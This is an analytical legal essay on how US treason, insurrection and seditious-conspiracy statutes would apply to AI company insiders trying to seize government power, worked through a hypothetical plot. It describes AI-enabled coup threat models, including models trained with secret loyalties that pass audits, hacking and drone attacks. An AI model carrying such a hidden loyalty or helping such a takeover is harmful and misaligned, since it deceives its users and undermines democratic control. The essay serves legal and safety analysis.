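# Criminal statutes that would apply to a private attempt to seize state power with AI

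## What would a private seizure of power with AI involve, and how does criminal law examine it?

A private seizure of state power is an attempt by people who hold no public office to take control of a government outside the law. Nearly every country punishes some form of it, mostly under statutes on treason, rebellion and conspiracy that legislators wrote with armies, mobs and political factions in mind. Researchers now ask whether insiders at an artificial intelligence company, meaning executives or employees with privileged access to its systems, could attempt it with very few accomplices, since AI systems might do work that used to need soldiers, officials and technicians. No court has tried such a case, so lawyers have to work out which crimes would cover it from existing statutes and the judgments on them.

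### Four routes to power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an AI strategy research institute. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. A company insider could take four of the routes they describe.

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it has been trained to serve one person secretly while appearing to serve its users. Davidson and his co-authors compare such a system to a human spy. An executive could order the company's AI systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on in turn, until systems loyal to the executive were working in ministries or the armed forces. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, researchers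 can already train simple hidden loyalties into models that anyone can download, and an auditor who can only question the model and read its answers may miss them.

Exclusive access is simpler, because a few people just keep for themselves systems that are much better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy. With that advantage they could take the third route and break into automated weapons that the state already operates, disabling some and commanding others. This works only if the armed forces have come to rely on such weapons. The last route, a rapid and secret build-up of force, works even if they have not, because a company with its own factories and robots makes the weapons itself. In one of the report's scenarios, the government wants to break up a company, and its chief executive has robots make thousands of small drones and uses them to attack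 the capital.

The force need not be large. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the army from stepping in. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained that this works because soldiers want to be on the winning side, so a minority that convinces everyone it has already won may meet no resistance.

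All of this assumed AI far more capable than anything available when the report came out in April 2025. The report considered systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, which many researchers then thought plausible within five or ten years. AI has since moved closer to that level in cyber offence. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published by the British government's testers on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards off broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the newer model's median cost at $168. That model carries a "Critical" cyber rating, which OpenAI reserves for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws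 in many well-defended real-world systems with no human involved.

Insiders still face obstacles that a president would not. Davidson told AXRP that a company has exclusive access to its own models by default but must hide any loyalty it plants, while a head of state can openly demand obedient systems and claim a lawful reason. Someone might find the loyalty years later by running a new test on a stored copy of the model, or by examining training records if they survive. Prosecutors could use both as evidence. Separate, specialised systems would probably control the weapons, and military contractors would check the designs.

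Planting a secret loyalty in an AI system may not be a crime. Forethought gives it as an example of conduct that could help a coup without being technically illegal. A company that reserves its best model for its own executives usually breaks no law either. Whether the insiders have committed a crime therefore depends largely on what else they do and on their intent.

### The worked case

An invented plot gives these questions something definite to bite on. The chief executive of an American AI company and two of its engineers, all United States citizens, agree to take control of the federal government. They then do five things:

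1. They give a model a hidden loyalty to the executive and keep the strongest version for themselves.
2. They enter government computer networks without permission.
3. They deceive voters and threaten officials.
4. They falsify official election records.
5. They direct armed drones at the seat of government.

In the second version, the executive acts alone. On the executive's instructions, AI systems do everything the engineers did, and no other person knows of the plan.

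Steps 1, 2 and 5 follow the routes in the Forethought report, though step 2 covers civilian networks as well as military ones. Step 3 draws on the report's discussion of disinformation and political manoeuvre. The falsified records are an addition, included because election law has its own set of crimes. In both versions the government survives, because plotters who succeeded would be in charge of the prosecutors.

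### How a prosecutor matches conduct to elements

A prosecutor starts with the text of a statute rather than the gravity of the conduct. Lawyers break the statute into elements, which are the facts the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt for that crime. If the prosecution cannot prove one element, the charge fails, however strong the evidence for the others.

Section 2384 of title 18 of the United States Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, defines seditious conspiracy (18 U.S.C. § 2384). As worded in *Seditious conspiracy* (2021), the crime has roughly five elements: two or more persons; an agreement; one of several named aims, such as overthrowing the government or hindering the execution of a federal law; the use of force to achieve it; and a place under United States jurisdiction. In the first version of the worked case, the three people and their messages to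 one another would supply the persons and the agreement, and the drones are the obvious evidence of force. Without the drones, the force element would be in dispute. In the second version, even the first element is in doubt because only one human took part.

The same conduct can also meet the definition of an offence with far fewer elements. If a drone wrecks a door of the Capitol, prosecutors using 18 U.S.C. § 1361 must prove that the defendant willfully damaged federal property, but they need not prove an agreement or a political aim. Prosecutors often prefer charges of this kind. *Federal Criminal Law* (2021), a briefing the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service published six days after the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, found that the first federal charges were largely for offences against property and persons, such as unlawful entry, theft and assault, and not for treason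 or sedition.

Most crimes also have a mental element, or intent in the broad sense, which is a required state of mind such as purpose or knowledge. Suppose two engineers plant the same hidden loyalty, one honestly believing that it is a security exercise and the other trying to install the executive as ruler. Only the second has the purpose of helping someone take power.

Foster's *Mens Rea* (2021) explains that one crime can require different states of mind for different elements, so a lawyer has to ask which requirement attaches to which fact. For example, to be guilty of assault on a federal officer under 18 U.S.C. § 111, the attacker must intend the forcible act but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, need not know that the victim is a federal officer. State of mind is irrelevant for a small class of "strict liability" offences; the Congressional Research Service's *Mental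 States in Criminal Law* mentions rules on explosives and toxic substances. The main charges in the worked case are not strict liability offences, and proving what the insiders wanted and knew would take up much of any trial.

Two further concepts allow prosecution before a plan is complete. Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, and it is punishable even if the crime never happens. If the executive and an engineer agree to break into a government network, and the engineer rents office space for the job the next morning, both are guilty of conspiracy, even if the police arrest them before they try to break in.

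The rented office matters because the general federal conspiracy statute, 18 U.S.C. § 371, requires an "overt act", which is something one of the conspirators does to advance the plan. The act can be lawful in itself. Training a model to favour its maker (step 1) may not be an offence on its own, but it could serve as the overt act in a conspiracy to commit a crime. Conspiracy is also a separate offence from the crime agreed on, so a court can punish a defendant for both.

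A person acting alone can be guilty of attempt, which requires the intent to commit a particular crime and a substantial step towards it, beyond mere preparation. An engineer who looks up which office stores the vote totals has only prepared. If the engineer then tries a stolen password on that office's server, and fails because someone has cancelled the password, that is an attempted break-in.

Attempt can only partly replace conspiracy as a charge against the lone executive of the second version, because federal law has no general crime of attempt. Congress has to provide for it offence by offence, and the sections on insurrection and seditious conspiracy do not mention it. The insurrection section, the United States Code's *Rebellion or insurrection* (2022), instead uses broad verbs and applies to anyone who "incites, sets on foot, assists, or engages in" an uprising against federal authority.

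The statutory maximum is the longest sentence a statute allows, and it is usually well above what courts impose. An engineer convicted of insurrection, for example, could receive up to ten years in prison on that count.

Congress often sets a higher maximum sentence for an offence when an additional fact is present, and the prosecution must prove that fact like any other element. Damage to federal property carries at most one year in prison, or ten if the loss exceeds $1,000. The maximum applies to each count separately, and a judge can order sentences to run one after another, so a defendant convicted of several lesser offences may face more prison time than the most serious single charge would allow. Maximum sentences also only loosely match how serious the public considers each crime. The Congressional Research Service lists a maximum of twenty years for seditious conspiracy, which is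 an agreement, and ten for insurrection, which may be an actual uprising. Treason has a minimum of five years and can bring the death penalty.

### Federal and state crimes

The United States has a federal criminal law and a separate criminal law for each state. States may punish almost any harmful conduct within their borders, but Congress may do so only where the Constitution gives it a power to act, for instance over federal property, federal officers, interstate commerce or elections to Congress. Federal criminal law still covers a wide range of conduct. *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (Berris and Foster, 2024) mentions drug trafficking, assault, computer hacking and bribery as examples.

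Murder is ordinarily a state crime, the Congressional Research Service explains, but it becomes a federal one if it has some federal connection, such as taking place in certain federal buildings (18 U.S.C. § 1111) or having a federal officer or employee as its victim (§ 1114). Federal prosecutors could therefore bring a murder charge if a drone in the worked case killed a guard at the Capitol, but the state would normally prosecute if one of the plotters killed a county election clerk at home.

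State and federal law often both apply. States run elections, including those for president and Congress, so anyone who falsifies the results of a federal race is likely to break both. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019) that a state and the federal government may each prosecute a person for the same conduct, because they are separate sovereigns. The president can pardon federal offences but not state ones, so insiders allied with the president might escape the federal charges and still face state prosecution over the election records.

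Washington, the seat of government, is an exception because it lies in the District of Columbia, which belongs to no state. Federal prosecutors handle most serious adult crime there, including crime under the District's own code, and the president can pardon those offences too. The most violent step of the worked case would therefore take place where a second, independent prosecutor offers the least protection.

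### Why "coup" is not a US crime

In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes a military coup as a "sudden abrupt and illegal shift of power". A US prosecutor cannot charge anyone with a "coup". The word appears in no federal law that defines a crime, as The Marshall Project's *A Civilian's Guide to Insurrection Legalese* (2021) points out, and federal courts have been unable to punish conduct that Congress has not made criminal since *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812). The chapter on treason and sedition in the United States Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* lists treason, misprision of treason (knowing of treason and concealing it), rebellion or insurrection, seditious conspiracy, advocating the overthrow of the government, and several offences that concern the armed forces or recruitment against the United States.

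"Coup" describes a result, while the central offences in that chapter are defined by the means used: war, rebellion, or an agreement to use force. The Marshall Project treats "coup" as a near-synonym for overthrowing the government, which the laws on insurrection and sedition cover. That is fair for a coup with soldiers, but it fits less well when insiders take power through forged results and officials who trust a disloyal AI system, because it is debatable whether any of that amounts to force.

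Prosecutors would therefore have to combine charges for several kinds of offence. Treason, insurrection and seditious conspiracy come closest to covering the whole plot, and these charges depend most on the drones. Fraud on the government is the most likely charge for the concealment in step 1, if officials relied on the model. Election crimes cover the lies to voters and the false records, computer crime covers the entry into government networks, and the laws on threats and bribery cover the plotters' attempts to sway officials.

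## Would it be treason or insurrection?

Treason is the only crime that the US Constitution defines. Article III limits it to levying war against the United States or adhering to its enemies, "giving them Aid and Comfort". Congress may set the punishment but may not widen the definition. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2381, a traitor faces death, or at least five years in prison and a fine of at least $10,000, and can never again hold federal office. Crane and Pearlstein's *Treason Clause* explains that the framers kept the definition narrow because repressive governments had long used treason charges to silence legitimate opponents.

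Only a person who owes allegiance to the United States can commit treason against it. The three plotters in the worked case owe allegiance as citizens. Law professor Carlton Larson's *The forgotten constitutional law of treason and the enemy combatant problem* (2006) argues that almost all noncitizens present in the country also owe it allegiance, the main exception being members of an invading force. A foreign engineer at the company's California office could therefore be charged with treason, just as an American colleague could.

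### Why a domestic plot has to be "levying war"

In treason law, an "enemy" is a foreign nation or group with which the United States is in a declared or open war. Larson (2017) adds that a foreign cyberattack creates a state of war only if the United States chooses to treat it as one. The plotters in the worked case act for themselves, so an engineer who helps the executive is helping a fellow traitor, not an enemy. The "aid and comfort" branch would apply only if the plotters also helped a country already fighting the United States.

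The remaining form of treason, levying war, does not require a foreign power. Simpson (2018), in *Treason and Terror*, points out that the first treason cases under the Constitution concerned Americans who took up arms against federal authority at home. Simpson argues that prosecutors could charge a small group of residents with treason today for an attack inside the country, depending on what the attackers intended. No modern court has tested this argument, and the leading judgments on levying war are more than two centuries old.

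### The Burr cases and the "assemblage of men"

In 1806 Aaron Burr, a former vice president, was planning to seize western land from Spain and the United States and form a new country. *Dual Allegiance* (Gouzoules, 2020) describes a convoluted scheme that depended on troops under General James Wilkinson, who betrayed it. Two of Burr's associates, Erick Bollman and Samuel Swartwout, asked the Supreme Court to free them after soldiers brought them to Washington.

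In *Ex parte Bollman & Swartwout* (1807), Chief Justice John Marshall held that conspiring to levy war and levying it are distinct offences. Levying war requires "an actual assemblage of men for the purpose of executing a treasonable design". Enlisting recruits is not enough, and individual recruits travelling to a meeting place would probably not be enough either, because Marshall thought such travel too ambiguous. Detachments that gather in several places and march to a common meeting point would be enough. Marshall also quoted an earlier judge's view that a hundred people can levy war as well as a thousand, and that the force need not be strong enough to succeed.

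Marshall also said that once such a body has assembled, everyone in the conspiracy who performs any part, "however minute, or however remote from the scene of action", is a traitor. Prosecutors relied on that sentence when they tried Burr later that year. A small group of his followers had gathered on Blennerhassett Island in the Ohio River while Burr was elsewhere, and no one had used force there.

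Marshall presided at the trial and read his own words narrowly. According to the published report of the case, the Circuit Court, D. Virginia's *United States v. Burr*, the gathering must be warlike, with the appearance of force, and in a position to fight. A distant participant can be guilty, but only for the part they played. In the passages reprinted in Oxford University Press' *The Law of Treason in United States v. Burr*, Marshall says that advising others to assemble, and perhaps even arranging it, looks more like conspiracy than war. He left open whether someone who does only that commits treason at all. If it is treason, the court must first convict one of the people who assembled. The indictment alleged that Burr was on the island, but the evidence placed him elsewhere, and the jury acquitted him.

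Courts still rely on these rulings. Go Syfert's *Ex Parte Bollman & Swartwout*, an index of later citations, lists a 2025 opinion from the federal appeals court in Washington that relies on Marshall's description of levying war as a military enterprise.

Step 5 of the worked case, the drone attack on the seat of government, comes close to what Marshall described if the three plotters are standing at the launch site with armed drones around them. They have gathered for a treasonable purpose and are visibly ready to use force. Three is a very small number, but no case sets a minimum. Drones in unmarked shipping containers are harder to fit to his description, because nobody can see a force until the containers open.

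Suppose instead that the engineers launch the drones while the executive gives orders from an office a thousand miles away. The executive would be absent, as Burr was, but the prosecution would have a stronger case than Burr's prosecutors had, because commanding an attack while it is under way is taking part in the war, not just advising it beforehand. The indictment would have to charge that the executive gave those orders at that office.

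### One person with an army of machines

Only one person takes part in the second version of the worked case, so there is no assemblage of men. Larson sees two ways a court could handle this. It could read the old cases literally and hold that there is no treason without an assemblage. Or it could hold that the law requires force, and that Marshall spoke of assembled men only because nobody in 1807 could produce enough force alone. Larson finds it odd to worry more about three men with guns than about one with a nuclear bomb in a suitcase, and asks why flying an airliner into the Pentagon should count as levying war with two terrorists in the cockpit but not with one.

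Marshall's reasoning gives some support to the second reading. At the Burr trial, he said that a lone armed man sailing down the Ohio to attack New Orleans could not levy war because he was "apparently not in a condition" to do so. He also said that no single person could perform all the parts of a war of any length. Both statements concern what one person was able to do at the time. An executive who commands thousands of armed drones may well be in a condition to levy war.

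Marshall also supplied the argument for the literal reading. In *Bollman* he warned against stretching treason to cover doubtful cases, and said that Congress could punish such conduct under other laws, written calmly and before anyone knew whom they would apply to. A judge deciding whether a defendant may face execution on a new reading of a 1787 text has good reason to follow that advice. Treason by a lone executive is therefore arguable, but prosecutors could not rely on the charge.

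The same doubt can apply to the first version. Larson asks whether people who coordinate an attack online or by telephone, without ever meeting, have assembled. Three plotters in three cities, each running a share of the drones, would raise that question. A separate question is whether an attack made purely through computers counts as force. Larson answers it by comparing the attack with its nearest physical equivalent.

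### Two witnesses to the same act

Even a clear case of levying war can fail without the right evidence, because the Constitution allows a treason conviction only on the testimony of two witnesses to the same overt act or on a confession in open court. According to Gouzoules, Benjamin Franklin supported this rule at the Constitutional Convention because he thought treason prosecutions were "generally virulent" and perjury was too easy to use against the innocent.

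Other evidence cannot replace the testimony of two witnesses. Larson notes that a perfectly clear video of the crime would not be enough by itself, and doubts that there will often be two witnesses to someone directing an attack from a computer at home. Server logs, stored models and training records might prove the worked case to any expert, but prosecutors could use them only to support that testimony.

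The hundreds of people who saw the drones arrive wouldn't help the prosecution much either, because they could testify to the attack but not to who ordered it. Marshall required two witnesses to Burr's own part and refused to let the jury infer it from other facts. The Supreme Court ruled similarly in *Cramer v. United States* (1945), its first treason case in over a century. Anthony Cramer had met a former roommate who had landed from a German submarine to sabotage American industry. Two witnesses saw them together in a bar, but the court reversed the conviction because the meeting was innocent on its face. As Crane and Pearlstein explain, the court required two witnesses, at a minimum, for every act of the defendant from which the prosecution wanted the jury to infer aid to the enemy.

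*Cramer* concerned aid to an enemy, but a court could easily apply its reasoning to levying war. Two colleagues who watched an engineer start a training run could describe only ordinary work, while two people who heard the executive order the drones to fire on the Capitol could testify to an attack on the government. In the first version of the worked case, the witnesses to that order could be the engineers themselves, since the Constitution does not exclude accomplices as witnesses, and prosecutors might offer them lighter charges in return for testifying. In the second version the executive has no accomplices, so unless bystanders were in the room, only a confession in court could support a conviction.

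### The record of treason cases

The first federal treason convictions came out of the Whiskey Rebellion, an armed protest against a tax on spirits in western Pennsylvania in 1794. Justia's *Levying War* explains that the judges treated forcible resistance to the revenue laws as "constructive" levying of war, meaning that a court deems conduct to be war even though nobody tried to overthrow the government. President Washington pardoned the two convicted men. In 1799 John Fries and others forcibly resisted another federal tax in Pennsylvania, and a court convicted Fries on the same theory. President Adams concluded that the crime was not treason and pardoned the offenders. A prosecutor in the worked case would not need the constructive theory, because the plotters intend to replace the government.

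The Civil War produced very few treason convictions for a conflict of its size. Federal prosecutors indicted Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, but never tried him. The authorities in occupied New Orleans hanged William Mumford in 1862 for taking down a United States flag, and Gouzoules identifies this as the only execution for federal treason. In 1863 a federal court in California convicted several men who had fitted out a ship to attack Union vessels, and all later went free after a pardon or an oath of allegiance. Outside the American-ruled Philippines, those appear to be the last convictions for levying war against the United States.

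Later treason cases were about helping foreign enemies. The Supreme Court last upheld a conviction in 1952, when Tomoya Kawakita appealed his for brutality to American prisoners of war in Japan. A jury later convicted John Provoo, an American soldier, of helping his Japanese captors, but an appeals court reversed that verdict in 1954. Crane and Pearlstein know of only one person indicted for treason since, Adam Gadahn, a Californian who appeared in al-Qaeda propaganda videos. A grand jury charged him in 2006, and an American drone strike killed him in 2015 before any trial.

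States have their own treason laws. McConkie (2013), in *State Treason*, found that 43 states define the crime in a statute or constitution, though nearly half of those rely on constitutional clauses that are probably unenforceable without further legislation. Two state cases stand out:

- **Thomas Dorr, Rhode Island.** Dorr claimed to be governor in 1842 under a constitution that reformers had adopted without the legislature's consent. His supporters failed to seize an arsenal, and about 140 armed men then gathered under him and dispersed without a real fight. A jury convicted him and the court sentenced him to life in prison, but he was free after a year.
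- **John Brown, Virginia.** Brown led an attack on the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry in 1859, hoping to start a slave uprising. Virginia tried him for treason against the state, although he was not a Virginian, and hanged him.

Published counts of prosecutions for treason against individual states differ because they include different trials. McConkie counted two completed prosecutions since the Constitution took effect, those of Dorr and Brown. Gouzoules also includes Brown's followers and a West Virginia miners' leader convicted after an armed labour conflict in 1921. Gouzoules counts prosecutions in at least eight states, convictions in three, and four executions, all in Virginia.

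State treason law would add little to the worked case, because states cannot punish treason against the United States. It would matter if the plotters also attacked a state government. Virginia defines treason unusually broadly. In Brown's time, its definition included setting up a rival government within the state without the legislature's authority, and Gouzoules notes that Virginia's definition still goes further than the federal Constitution's. A charge of setting up a rival government would not obviously require force.

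Crane attributes the near disappearance of treason charges to the availability of other statutes. Federal prosecutors could still prove treason after *Cramer*, and they won nearly all of the roughly one dozen cases they brought. But the courts had made clear that prosecutors could charge disloyal conduct under other statutes without producing two witnesses, and Congress kept adding such statutes.

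### Insurrection

One alternative to a treason charge is the insurrection statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2383, which Congress first passed in 1862. It applies to anyone, whether or not they owe allegiance, and juries can convict on ordinary evidence. It covers people who start or join an uprising and those who give it "aid or comfort". The maximum sentence is ten years, and a conviction, as with treason, bars the offender from federal office. An executive who wanted to govern might care as much about that bar as about the prison sentence.

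A defendant might object that insurrection under section 2383 is treason under another name, so the two-witness rule should apply. The objection has some basis. The court in the 1863 California case read the original insurrection law as covering treason, and the Supreme Court warned in *Cramer* that Congress could not escape the rule merely by renaming the offence. Pearlstein reports that lower courts have mostly avoided the issue by finding an element of treason that the other crime lacks, such as the breach of allegiance. Section 2383 does not mention allegiance, so the objection would probably fail, but no court appears to have decided the point for this statute.

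*Final Report of the Special Counsel Under 28 C.F.R. § 600.8* (Smith, 2025) contains the fullest modern discussion of § 2383. In it, Jack Smith explains why he did not charge Donald Trump with insurrection over the attempt to overturn the 2020 election. He relied instead on conspiracy and obstruction charges, which he dropped after Trump won the presidency again in 2024. Some of his reasons for not charging insurrection would also hamper a case against company insiders.

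Smith could not find a usable definition of insurrection. Several judges had called the attack on the Capitol an insurrection, but never in a case that required them to define the word as used in § 2383. The old cases gave no guidance on how to tell an insurrection from a riot. The sources Smith did find were grand jury instructions from the 1894 railway strikes, dictionary entries, and disputes over insurance policies that exclude damage from insurrections. One legal dictionary defines an insurrection as an organised, armed uprising that threatens the government's stability. A 1974 insurance case described it as a violent uprising by a group or movement with the specific purpose of overthrowing the government and taking its powers.

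The worked case fits these descriptions better than a riot does in purpose and organisation, because the insiders planned the attack, armed themselves for it and meant to rule afterwards. But there may be too few of them. One of the 1894 instructions referred to "open and active opposition of a number of persons", enough to make a general uprising in the area. Three people hardly amount to that, and one person does not. None of these sources binds a court interpreting § 2383 today, and a judge might accept an argument like Larson's that the test is force, not headcount. Still, "uprising" suggests a crowd more strongly than "war" does, so the insiders' small numbers may be an even greater obstacle here than under the treason clause.

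Smith found no sign that anyone had been charged under the statute in more than a hundred years. A law does not lapse through disuse, but this gap would be a problem for any prosecutor because every ruling would be new and the defence could appeal each one.

Trump's position as president raised a further problem. Smith found no case in which prosecutors had charged someone with insurrection for acting within the government to keep power, and the insurance decisions assumed an attack on the government from outside. This problem would not arise for executives and engineers who hold no public office, because they would be trying to overthrow the people in charge from outside the government, as insurrectionists traditionally do. It would return if they were working with a president who wanted to stay in office unlawfully.

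Smith's last difficulty was connecting Trump to the violence. He had no evidence that Trump had directly engaged in insurrection, and apparently nobody had ever been prosecuted under § 2383 for inciting or assisting one. A defendant charged with incitement can also raise a free-speech defence. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish a speaker for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Smith thought there were reasonable arguments that Trump's speech on January 6 met this test, but he had no direct evidence, such as a message to a co-conspirator, that Trump wanted the full scale of the violence.

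In 2023, the Colorado Supreme Court found that Trump had engaged in insurrection and was ineligible for the state's presidential primary ballot. The US Supreme Court later reversed the decision on other grounds. The Colorado judges were applying the Fourteenth Amendment in a civil case, while Jack Smith had to consider what he could prove to a criminal jury beyond reasonable doubt. Smith's report therefore doesn't prove the judges wrong, although the Volokh Conspiracy's *Jack Smith Explains Why He Did Not Charge Trump With Insurrection* treats it as proof that they were.

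An executive who orders armed drones to attack engages in the attack directly and does not need to incite anyone. An order to a machine is not advocacy, so free speech would become an issue only if prosecutors relied on step 3 and argued, for example, that false messages to voters had brought an armed crowd onto the streets. The evidence of intent may also be better, since the executive's instructions to the AI systems could survive in the company's records. An engineer who only supplied software for the drones would be harder to prosecute than the executive, because the charge would rest on "assists" or "aid or comfort", which remain as untested as they were for Smith.

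Smith also had other charges that courts had interpreted many times, and he concluded that an insurrection charge would not let him present any more evidence at trial. Prosecutors with three defendants and a record of their agreement might also decide against charging insurrection. They would have more reason to charge a lone executive under § 2383, because its text does not require a second person, as the seditious conspiracy statute does.

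### If the drones never fly

Steps 1 to 4 are not treason by themselves. Training a model with a hidden loyalty and breaking into government networks to prepare the attack resemble the recruiting and planning that Marshall held insufficient for treason in 1807. Larson likens changing the results on a voting machine to stuffing a ballot box, which is a crime but not treason, and the same is true of forging election records. These steps are also unlikely to count as insurrection, because they depend on officials noticing nothing, whereas an insurrection is an open uprising against the government. Threats to officials come closer, but a threat made in private still falls far short of an uprising.

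The attack could change how the law treats the acts that led up to it. Under *Bollman*, a conspirator who plays even a small part in a war is a traitor once someone has actually levied it. There is a strong case that this covers an engineer who keeps the disloyal model running during the attack so that it blinds the Capitol's defences. It is much less certain that it covers an engineer who trained the model a year earlier and then left the company, because Marshall's later ruling puts advice and preparation nearer to conspiracy than to treason. In either case, prosecutors would need two witnesses to what the engineer did.

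Colleagues who stay silent may also commit a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2382, anyone who owes allegiance to the United States and learns of a treason must promptly tell the president, a governor or a judge, or face up to seven years in prison for misprision of treason. The duty begins only once treason has occurred, so the law covers an employee who learns after a drone attack who sent the drones and hides it, but not an employee's silence about the AI's hidden loyalty before the attack.

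If the police arrested the plotters the day before the attack, a treason charge would almost certainly fail. It might succeed if armed drones already stood ready in plain view, since Marshall once spoke of "being in a condition to employ" force as well as of using it. An insurrection charge would also be weak, though prosecutors could argue that the plotters had "set on foot" an uprising that never happened. Marshall called a conspiracy to overthrow the government by force a grave crime, but left it to Congress to punish it as a crime other than treason.

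## Would it be seditious conspiracy?

In 1861, about a hundred days into the Civil War, Congress created the lesser crime that Marshall had left to it. Federal prosecutors had little except treason to use against the rebellion's supporters, so Congress made it a crime to conspire to overthrow or oppose the government by force. That law is now 18 U.S.C. § 2384. Judge Amit Mehta recounts this history in *United States v. Watkins*, a June 2022 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He quotes one of the bill's sponsors, Senator Lyman Trumbull, who told the Senate that the bill was not meant to punish traitors under another name.

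### Five aims, pursued by force

Prosecutors must prove that two or more people, somewhere under United States jurisdiction, agreed to do at least one of five things:

1. overthrow, put down or destroy the government by force;
2. levy war against the United States;
3. oppose the government's authority by force;
4. prevent, hinder or delay the execution of any federal law by force;
5. seize, take or possess federal property by force, against the government's authority.

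Congress raised the maximum sentence from six years to twenty in 1956, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Two years earlier, Puerto Rican nationalists had opened fire in the House of Representatives and wounded five members. Unlike the sections on treason and insurrection, § 2384 does not bar an offender from federal office. The Fourteenth Amendment bars insurrectionists only if they had earlier sworn an oath to the Constitution as public officials, which most company insiders never have. An executive who never swore that oath and was convicted only of seditious conspiracy could therefore still run for president.

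The drone attack in the worked case fits the first aim most directly. Prosecutors wouldn't need to charge a conspiracy to levy war, which would reopen the argument about whether three people can be an "assemblage of men". The fifth aim would fit a plan to capture the armed forces' own drones. The fourth aim is very broad on its face, and *Breathing New Life into an Old Statute* (Keppler, 2024) found that appeal courts have discussed it more often than the others. Rozenshtein, in *Seditious Conspiracy Is the Real Domestic Terrorism Statute* (2022), thinks the section as a whole could plausibly cover people who smash up a federal vehicle, though he regards so grave a charge as overkill for that conduct.

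Courts have read the seditious conspiracy statute narrowly. In *Baldwin v. Franks* (1887), Californians had conspired to drive Chinese labourers out of a town, although a treaty obliged the United States to protect them. The Supreme Court held that this was not seditious conspiracy, because the men used force against the labourers and not against the government in its efforts to protect them. Appeal courts followed *Baldwin* in 1920 and 1921 in ruling for radicals who had tried to disrupt war production through strikes. One of those courts reasoned that a manufacturer with a government contract does not become a government official. If the three insiders planned only to destroy a rival company's data centre, § 2384 would probably not apply, even if the armed forces relied on that company's models.

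Judge Timothy Kelly described another limit in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022). The defendants led the Proud Boys, a far-right group that took part in the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. Kelly agreed with them that conspirators must mean to stop a law from operating at all, not just to escape it in a single case. A drug dealer who assaults a witness, for example, obstructs one prosecution rather than the drug laws. But Congress carries out the laws on counting electoral votes only once after each presidential election, in one place and for the whole country. Anyone who stops the count therefore stops those laws in what is effectively their only application.

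Insiders who timed their drones for the count would meet this test in the same way. If they struck on an ordinary day, prosecutors might struggle to name a law whose execution the attack was meant to stop, and would do better to allege a plan to overthrow the government. Prosecutors would not have to name an official the plotters meant to attack, because Kelly and Mehta both treated the crime as against the government as a whole.

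The Proud Boys also argued that sedition requires a belief that the law itself is invalid, and that they only thought Congress was misapplying it. Kelly replied that motive is not an element of the crime. But what defendants think they are doing can matter a great deal. The law professor David Sklansky, in remarks that Stanford Law School republished, said that people who think they are plotting to protect the government arguably lack the guilty mind that the crime requires. An executive's belief that politicians are too foolish to govern in an age of AI is a motive, and the executive still intends to overthrow them. An engineer who believes the executive's story that the president has secretly ordered the drones to defend the Capitol does not intend to oppose the government.

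### Guilt before any attack

Agreeing to the plan is enough to commit this crime. Unlike the general conspiracy statute, § 2384 does not mention an overt act. In *Whitfield v. United States* (2005), a money laundering case, the Supreme Court refused to add an overt-act requirement to a conspiracy law that Congress had written without one. The same reasoning should apply to § 2384.

The defendant in *United States v. Rodriguez* (1986) belonged to a clandestine group that wanted independence for Puerto Rico, and he had planned with others to bomb a Marine Corps facility in Chicago. He argued that § 2384 in effect punished treason without requiring the overt act and two witnesses that the Constitution demands. The appeals court upheld the statute. As Keppler explains, the judges reasoned that seditious conspiracy differs from treason because it does not depend on allegiance and nobody can commit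 it alone. They also accepted that Congress wanted to allow arrests before a conspiracy turned violent. The federal appeals court in New York rejected a similar challenge in 1999.

Section 2384 therefore applies if the police arrest the plotters the day before the attack, when a treason charge would almost certainly fail. It would also apply if the arrest came months earlier. The three insiders commit the crime when they agree to send armed drones against the government, even if they have not yet bought a drone. An engineer who agrees on Monday and backs out on Tuesday is still guilty, although leaving would limit the engineer's liability for what the others did afterwards.

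In practice prosecutors look for acts anyway, because acts are good evidence that people meant what they said. Their indictment of the Oath Keepers, an antigovernment group that also took part in the Capitol attack, devoted 23 pages to overt acts. In the worked case they would point to the secret training that gave the model its hidden loyalty, because that would be hard to explain as idle talk.

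### Where talk ends and agreement begins

American law protects a great deal of talk about overthrowing the government, as the history of the Smith Act of 1940, now 18 U.S.C. § 2385, shows. The Act punishes anyone who advocates the violent overthrow of any federal, state or local government in the United States, organises a group for that purpose, or joins one knowing its purpose. The maximum sentence is again twenty years, and an offender cannot work for the federal government for five years after conviction. A person acting alone can violate the Act, but not § 2384.

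The Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders under the Smith Act in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). In *Yates v. United States* (1957), it overturned the convictions of fourteen other party members, partly because the trial judge had not made the jury distinguish between urging people to act and teaching a doctrine in the abstract. The Court also held that "organize" meant only founding a group, so Congress expanded the definition in 1962 to include recruiting new members. *Brandenburg*'s test of imminent lawless action later protected even some direct calls for violence. The Act remains in force, but prosecutors have rarely used it since *Yates*.

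The Act would add little to the worked case, because people planning a secret seizure of power have every reason not to advertise it. An executive may publish an essay arguing that AI should replace elected government, and even that force would be justified, as long as the essay does not incite imminent lawbreaking. The Act might matter if the executive used the company's chatbot to urge millions of users to take up arms that afternoon.

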